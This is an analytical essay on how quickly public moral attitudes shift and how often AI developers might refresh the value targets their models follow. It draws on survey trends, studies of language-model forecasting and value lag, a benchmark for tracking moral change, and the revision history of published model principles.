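Surveys can't determine the tolerance, because it is a judgment about how much error is acceptable. Ten points is at least a conventional choice, since Saha and colleagues count a language model's prediction of a survey result as accurate if it is within 0.10. A developer whose system acts only on the majority's view could instead use the distance to 50%, where the majority flips. The tolerance would then be five points for a practice that 55% of people accept and forty points for one that 90% accept.

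A schedule based on the average question is too slow for the questions that change fastest. A developer who applied the tolerance to the average of the 1960 basket would revise the target every 14 years, by which time the figure for interracial marriage would be off by 20 points. Setting the schedule by the fastest question avoids this and costs little, because one survey of a thousand people can cover dozens of questions. The main drawback is that frequent revision copies more sampling error into the target.

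### When opinion doesn't move steadily

American support for the death penalty fell by four points between 1960 and 2026, an average of 0.06 points a year. At that rate, support would take 165 years to move ten points, which gives a refresh interval of 165 years. But support had already moved by more than ten points by 1966, six years after the snapshot.

Acceptance of same-sex relations breaks the rule because it sped up. The share of Americans calling them "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 13% in 1990. At that rate, a developer in 1990 would have expected a snapshot to take 85 years to become ten points out of date. The share then rose by 1.6 points a year, so the snapshot would have been that far out by about 1996, again after six years.

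In both cases, a six-year schedule based on the fastest long-run trend in the table would have been about right. This suggests that developers should assume attitudes on a question could start changing as fast as they have on any comparable question, even if they have changed slowly so far. Even that isn't fully safe, since Republican support for same-sex marriage fell ten points in a little over two years.

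A revision can also make a target worse if attitudes later reverse. In the General Social Survey, acceptance of same-sex relations was 57% in 2018, 62% in 2021 and 55% in 2024. A developer who updated the target in 2021 would have been seven points out by 2024, compared with two points for one who had kept the 2018 figure. The newest reading is therefore not always the best guide to the next one, though updating was still the sensible choice in 2021 because nobody could have known that acceptance would fall.

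### Fixed dates or new readings

A developer could revise whenever a new survey reading differs from the stored one by more than some amount, instead of on a fixed schedule. For acceptance of same-sex relations, a six-year schedule starting in 1973 would have led to eight revisions by 2024, two of them before 1990, when almost nothing had changed. Checking the readings for 1973, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2018, 2021 and 2024, and revising only after a ten-point difference, would have led to three revisions, in 2000, 2010 and 2018.

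That trigger reacts late, though. By 2000 the stored figure was already 18 points out. To stay within the tolerance, the developer has to act before opinion reaches it, because opinion keeps moving between surveys and while researchers prepare the results. The right trigger is therefore

$$\text{trigger} = \text{tolerance} - \text{annual rate}\times(\text{years between surveys}+\text{years before release})$$

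NORC runs the General Social Survey every two years and released the 2022 data in May 2023, so a delay of half a year is realistic. For an attitude moving by 1.7 points a year, the trigger is 10 − 1.7 × 2.5, or about 5.8 points. The margin of error on the difference between two polls of a thousand people is almost the same, about 5.7 points. With a smaller tolerance or a faster trend, the trigger would fall below that margin, and the developer would be reacting to sampling noise.

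The method can fail altogether with the World Values Survey, which Americans last answered in 2017. An attitude moving at Spain's rate of 1.3 points a year would shift by nearly 12 points in nine years, so it could exceed the tolerance before there were any new survey results.

Triggers also can't work for questions that pollsters don't ask, because there are no results to track. In 2021, Gallup asked Americans for the first time about the morality of changing one's gender, so a snapshot from 2015 would have had no figure to compare with the result. The two rules seem to work best together, with triggers for the questions that pollsters repeat often and a fixed date for reviewing everything else, including which questions belong in the basket.

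### Forecasting the next survey

A developer who could forecast opinion could revise the target before it went out of date. In the cleanest test of such forecasting, Ghenis gave OpenAI's GPT-4o six past readings of American acceptance of same-sex relations, from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. He told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021 and asked for the 2024 figure. The model's training text ended in October 2023, and NORC collected the 2024 answers from April to December of that year, so the answers could not have been in it.

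GPT-4o forecast 69%, with a 90% confidence interval from 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 54.7%, so the forecast was 14 points too high. The forecast also implied a rise of 2.3 points a year, faster than in any earlier period in the prompt.

Ghenis compared language models with four standard methods. The simplest repeats the last observed value. The second fits a straight line to past readings. The third, ARIMA, predicts the next change from the size of the last one. The fourth, Holt's method, projects a trend but gives more weight to recent readings. The first two are easy to work out from the six figures in his prompt. Repeating the last value gives 62%, an error of seven points, and a straight line fitted to all six gives about 61%, an error of six. Both methods missed the fall, but their errors were about half as large as GPT-4o's.

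An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, did better in an earlier, less strict test. Ghenis asked it to predict the 2024 answers to 16 other questions from figures up to 2010. Its average error was 6.4 points, against 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figure, and his results table marks the direction of change as correct for 14 of the 16. But the model's training text ran to September 2021, so, as Ghenis acknowledges, it may have included published results for most of the forecast period.

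The survey's move from face-to-face interviews to web questionnaires probably accounts for little of the 2024 fall in acceptance, even if people admit disapproval more readily online. Acceptance was still 61% in 2022, after the move, and most of the fall came between 2022 and 2024, when, according to Ghenis, the method stayed the same. Gallup, which interviews people by telephone, also recorded a sharp drop, in 2023.

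The study is thin. It has one author, who did not preregister his analysis, and the preprint's citations appear as question marks. The strict test covers only two questions and one three-year period. On the second question, support for legalising marijuana, GPT-4o forecast 73% and the actual figure was 68.5%, again below its 90% interval. Across his tests, the 90% intervals from both the language models and the standard methods contained the true answer about half the time or less. A developer who used such intervals to decide how long a target would last would be overconfident.

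Ghenis thinks the 2024 fall is probably short-term and that developers should forecast the values people would hold in material abundance. He points out that in 2024, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest. He concedes that the gap could also come from education or from where people live. But no survey can disprove a forecast about conditions that don't yet exist. Ghenis doesn't claim that a correct forecast would settle what an AI ought to do.

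Estimating past attitudes is much easier than forecasting future ones. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained language models on the answers of 68,846 Americans to the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, and the models did well at estimating answers for years when the survey had not asked a question. When a question has been asked both before and after the missing year, a model rarely has to predict where a trend will turn. This could help a developer reconstruct a missing figure for the date of a snapshot, but it is of little use for predicting attitudes over the next decade.

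### How far behind today's models are

A current language model already contains something like a snapshot of values, whether or not its developers intended it to. Daryani and colleagues estimated the age of this snapshot in four models. They asked each model, without mentioning a year, how people in each country would answer the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They then found which past wave of the World Values Survey each answer most resembled and counted the years between that wave and the country's latest one.

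| Model | Average lag | Lag in survey waves | Countries where the latest wave fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 0.89 | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0.69 | about 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0.67 | about 57% |

The latest surveys are themselves old. If a country's last interviews were in 2018, a model that lags them by seven years would reflect attitudes from 2011, 15 years before 2026. That gap is more than twice the refresh interval for American attitudes to same-sex marriage.

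However, the measure exaggerates the lag. There is no wave after the latest one for a model to match, so every error counts as being behind. If a model's answer matched one of a country's waves at random, the average lag would be one wave in the 26 countries surveyed three times and one and a half in the 14 surveyed four times, or about 1.2 waves overall. All four models had a shorter average lag than this, but for Claude the difference is within the margin of error. Averaged over the countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest wave and further from each earlier one, which is better evidence that the answers reflect recent attitudes.

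The *ChronoCulture* results need the same caution. Saha and colleagues asked six models to predict how a country would answer a question, without giving a date, and the newest survey was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. But many questions had several earlier surveys, any of which could be the closest match. The researchers compared one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with a random choice of year. The newest survey was the closest match 55% of the time where there were two surveys, against 50% expected by chance, and 36% of the time where there were three or more, against 31%. So that model's answers lean only slightly toward the present.

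The models' errors come partly from outdated information and partly from bias, and newer training text might correct only the outdated part. Nearly all of the countries moved towards the secular and self-expression ends of the map, so a model relying on old data should place them too far back on both axes. Three of the four models did place countries too close to the traditional end. But three of the four also placed them further towards self-expression than the latest survey did, which makes the models look ahead of the population on tolerance and gender equality.

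Telling a model the date hardly improves its answers. Daryani and colleagues found that the average distance between Gemini's answer and the latest survey was 0.153 when the prompt named only the country and 0.151 when it also named the year. Most countries take roughly a decade to move about 0.15 on the same map. Saha and colleagues found that naming a year improved between 20% and 44% of predictions, depending on the model and the year, and made a similar share worse. Naming the year clearly helped only when the question was about an earlier year and opinion had since moved a long way.

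How the model is asked matters more. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models. They told the model which country the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. For three of the four models, prediction came closest to the survey. GPT-5.4's distance from the survey fell from 0.34 with no country named to 0.27. Each model gave a single answer, which the researchers compared with the whole population's spread of answers, so even the best possible answer would have left some distance.

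Some researchers and companies want to use language models in place of survey respondents, but that would be a bad way to decide when to revise a target. When a population's attitudes had shifted by 0.20 or more, the six models that Saha and colleagues tested typically predicted between 26% and 40% of the change. A real shift of 20 points would therefore look like five to eight points, and a ten-point trigger would not go off. Those figures leave out the 10% to 33% of the largest shifts where a model predicted no change. The models also predicted noticeable change on about a third of the questions where opinion had not changed. They were worst at following large changes in South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, where developers are often short of survey data too.

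### Training systems to follow moral change

Qiu and colleagues approached the problem by building a test for methods that keep an AI's values up to date. They took Meta's Llama 3 models and continued their training on text from one century at a time, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting models stand in for the people of each century. A second model, the AI under test, learns from the stand-ins' preferences as the centuries pass, and the researchers score it on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. There are three tasks:

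- In PG-Follow, the AI has to match the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, the AI sees the same evidence but scores more for matching the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI's answers also become training text for the human stand-ins, so its values influence theirs. The score depends on how close the stand-ins come to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method, lifelong alignment, retrains the AI on each new century's preferences. Extrapolative methods estimate the preferences of future centuries and train the AI on those estimates. One version uses the differences between successive centuries to estimate preferences one century ahead. Another also uses the changes in those differences to estimate preferences two centuries ahead.

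The researchers ran each task with two training techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, a simpler relative that doesn't use a reward model. Lifelong alignment had the best score in three of the six combinations of task and technique, and the elaborate extrapolation had the best score in the other three. With direct preference optimization, following the present scored 7.03 out of a possible nine on PG-Follow, and the elaborate extrapolation scored 6.68. On PG-Predict the scores were 31.7 and 30.1, so following the present did slightly better even on the task designed to reward prediction.

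The simpler extrapolation was never the best method. Qiu and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on instinct about moral progress, and GPT-4o's failure in the Ghenis test points the same way. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory. Some runs failed because the training had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and only one method completed PG-Coevolve with reinforcement learning, so it won by default. They also report that the stand-ins reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent.

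A deeper problem with PG-Coevolve is that it uses recorded history as the standard of progress. An AI scores well if it moves the simulated people towards what people in later centuries came to believe. That would reward an AI for speeding up the abolition of slavery, but also for speeding up any later change for the worse, and it would penalise an AI that led people to something better than what happened. The task is useful for measuring how far an AI delays or distorts recorded change, as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of moral quality.

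### How often developers revise their documents

Some companies now publish the principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it in February, April, September, October and December 2025. That is five revisions in 19 months, or one every four months on average. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023. It replaced this with a much longer one 32 months later, in January 2026, and said it expected to revise it again.

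Both gaps are much shorter than six years, so with a ten-point tolerance almost no national trend looks fast enough to put the documents out of date. Only the recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage would have exceeded the tolerance within 32 months.

This comparison is too generous, because the companies didn't revise the documents to keep up with public opinion. OpenAI's changes in late 2025, for example, dealt largely with users in emotional distress and with teenagers. A recent document can also contain old values. Anthropic's 2023 constitution took several of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. That may be a strength, since broad principles tend to outlast judgments on specific issues.

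The documents also contain few verdicts on disputed moral questions. Both companies want their models to give a balanced account of contested subjects by default, but the judgment of which subjects are contested can still go out of date. If a subject counts as contested while neither side has 70% of the public, marriage between Black and white Americans was contested from about 1974 to about 2002, based on straight-line estimates between Gallup's polls. A system that kept the 1970 list of settled subjects would have treated disapproval as settled for decades too long, and one that kept the 1990 list would still be giving both sides today.

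Rewriting the principles doesn't update the rest of the model either, because the training text and the raters' judgments have their own dates. The four models that Daryani and colleagues tested were all recent, and their developers release new ones several times a year. Yet the models' pictures of attitudes in most countries were imprecise by about as much as attitudes change in a decade. Frequent releases make it easy to revise a target, but they don't ensure that anyone has compared it with a survey.

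### A baseline for change that AI may be causing

All of these rates describe how fast attitudes changed when hardly anyone discussed moral questions with a chatbot. Nearly all the available World Values Survey interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as did the surveys in *ChronoCulture*. If attitudes now start to change much faster, AI systems will be one possible cause.

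A simple test is to compare each new rate with the fastest one on record for the same question. Before 2022, American acceptance of same-sex relations had never risen by more than about two points a year over any of the longer periods. Between 2022 and 2024 it fell by about three points a year, so the test would flag it. But that alone isn't evidence that AI caused the fall. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested lean towards more self-expression than the populations they describe, and self-expression values include acceptance of homosexuality. If chatbots were pulling Americans towards the models' values, acceptance should have risen.

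The measured rate of change also depends on the length of the comparison. A sampling error of four points looks like a change of two points a year over two years, but only 0.2 points a year over twenty. New two-year rates will therefore look unusually fast beside old twenty-year ones unless researchers compare periods of the same length.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when researchers check thousands of questions. If a threshold catches the fastest 1% of ordinary changes, applying it to all 10,360 question-and-country pairs in *ChronoCulture* would flag about 104 of them even if AI had no effect. A pattern across many questions would be much stronger evidence. If AI were responsible, attitudes should move towards the models' typical answers, and they should move more among heavy users of the models and in countries where use spread early. People who choose to use chatbots differ from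 those who don't, so researchers would need to compare how each group's views changed, not only their final views.

Unusually slow change deserves the same attention. Qiu and colleagues worry mainly that AI systems will reinforce existing values, which would show up as attitudes that stop changing. A developer who kept recalculating the refresh interval from recent data would then revise the target less often just when AI's influence on attitudes was strongest. At a rate of 1.7 points a year the interval is six years, but if AI slowed change to 0.3 points a year, the calculated interval would be 33 years. Developers can guard against this by treating the rates from before 2022 as a minimum, so that slower recent change never lengthens the interval.

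Television, political parties and social media all shaped the baseline rates from before 2022, and any of them could cause a sudden shift now. The baseline also gets harder to use over time as other causes of change build up. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey will be the first to show how attitudes in many countries have moved since chatbots came into wide use, but it will add only one new interval for each country.
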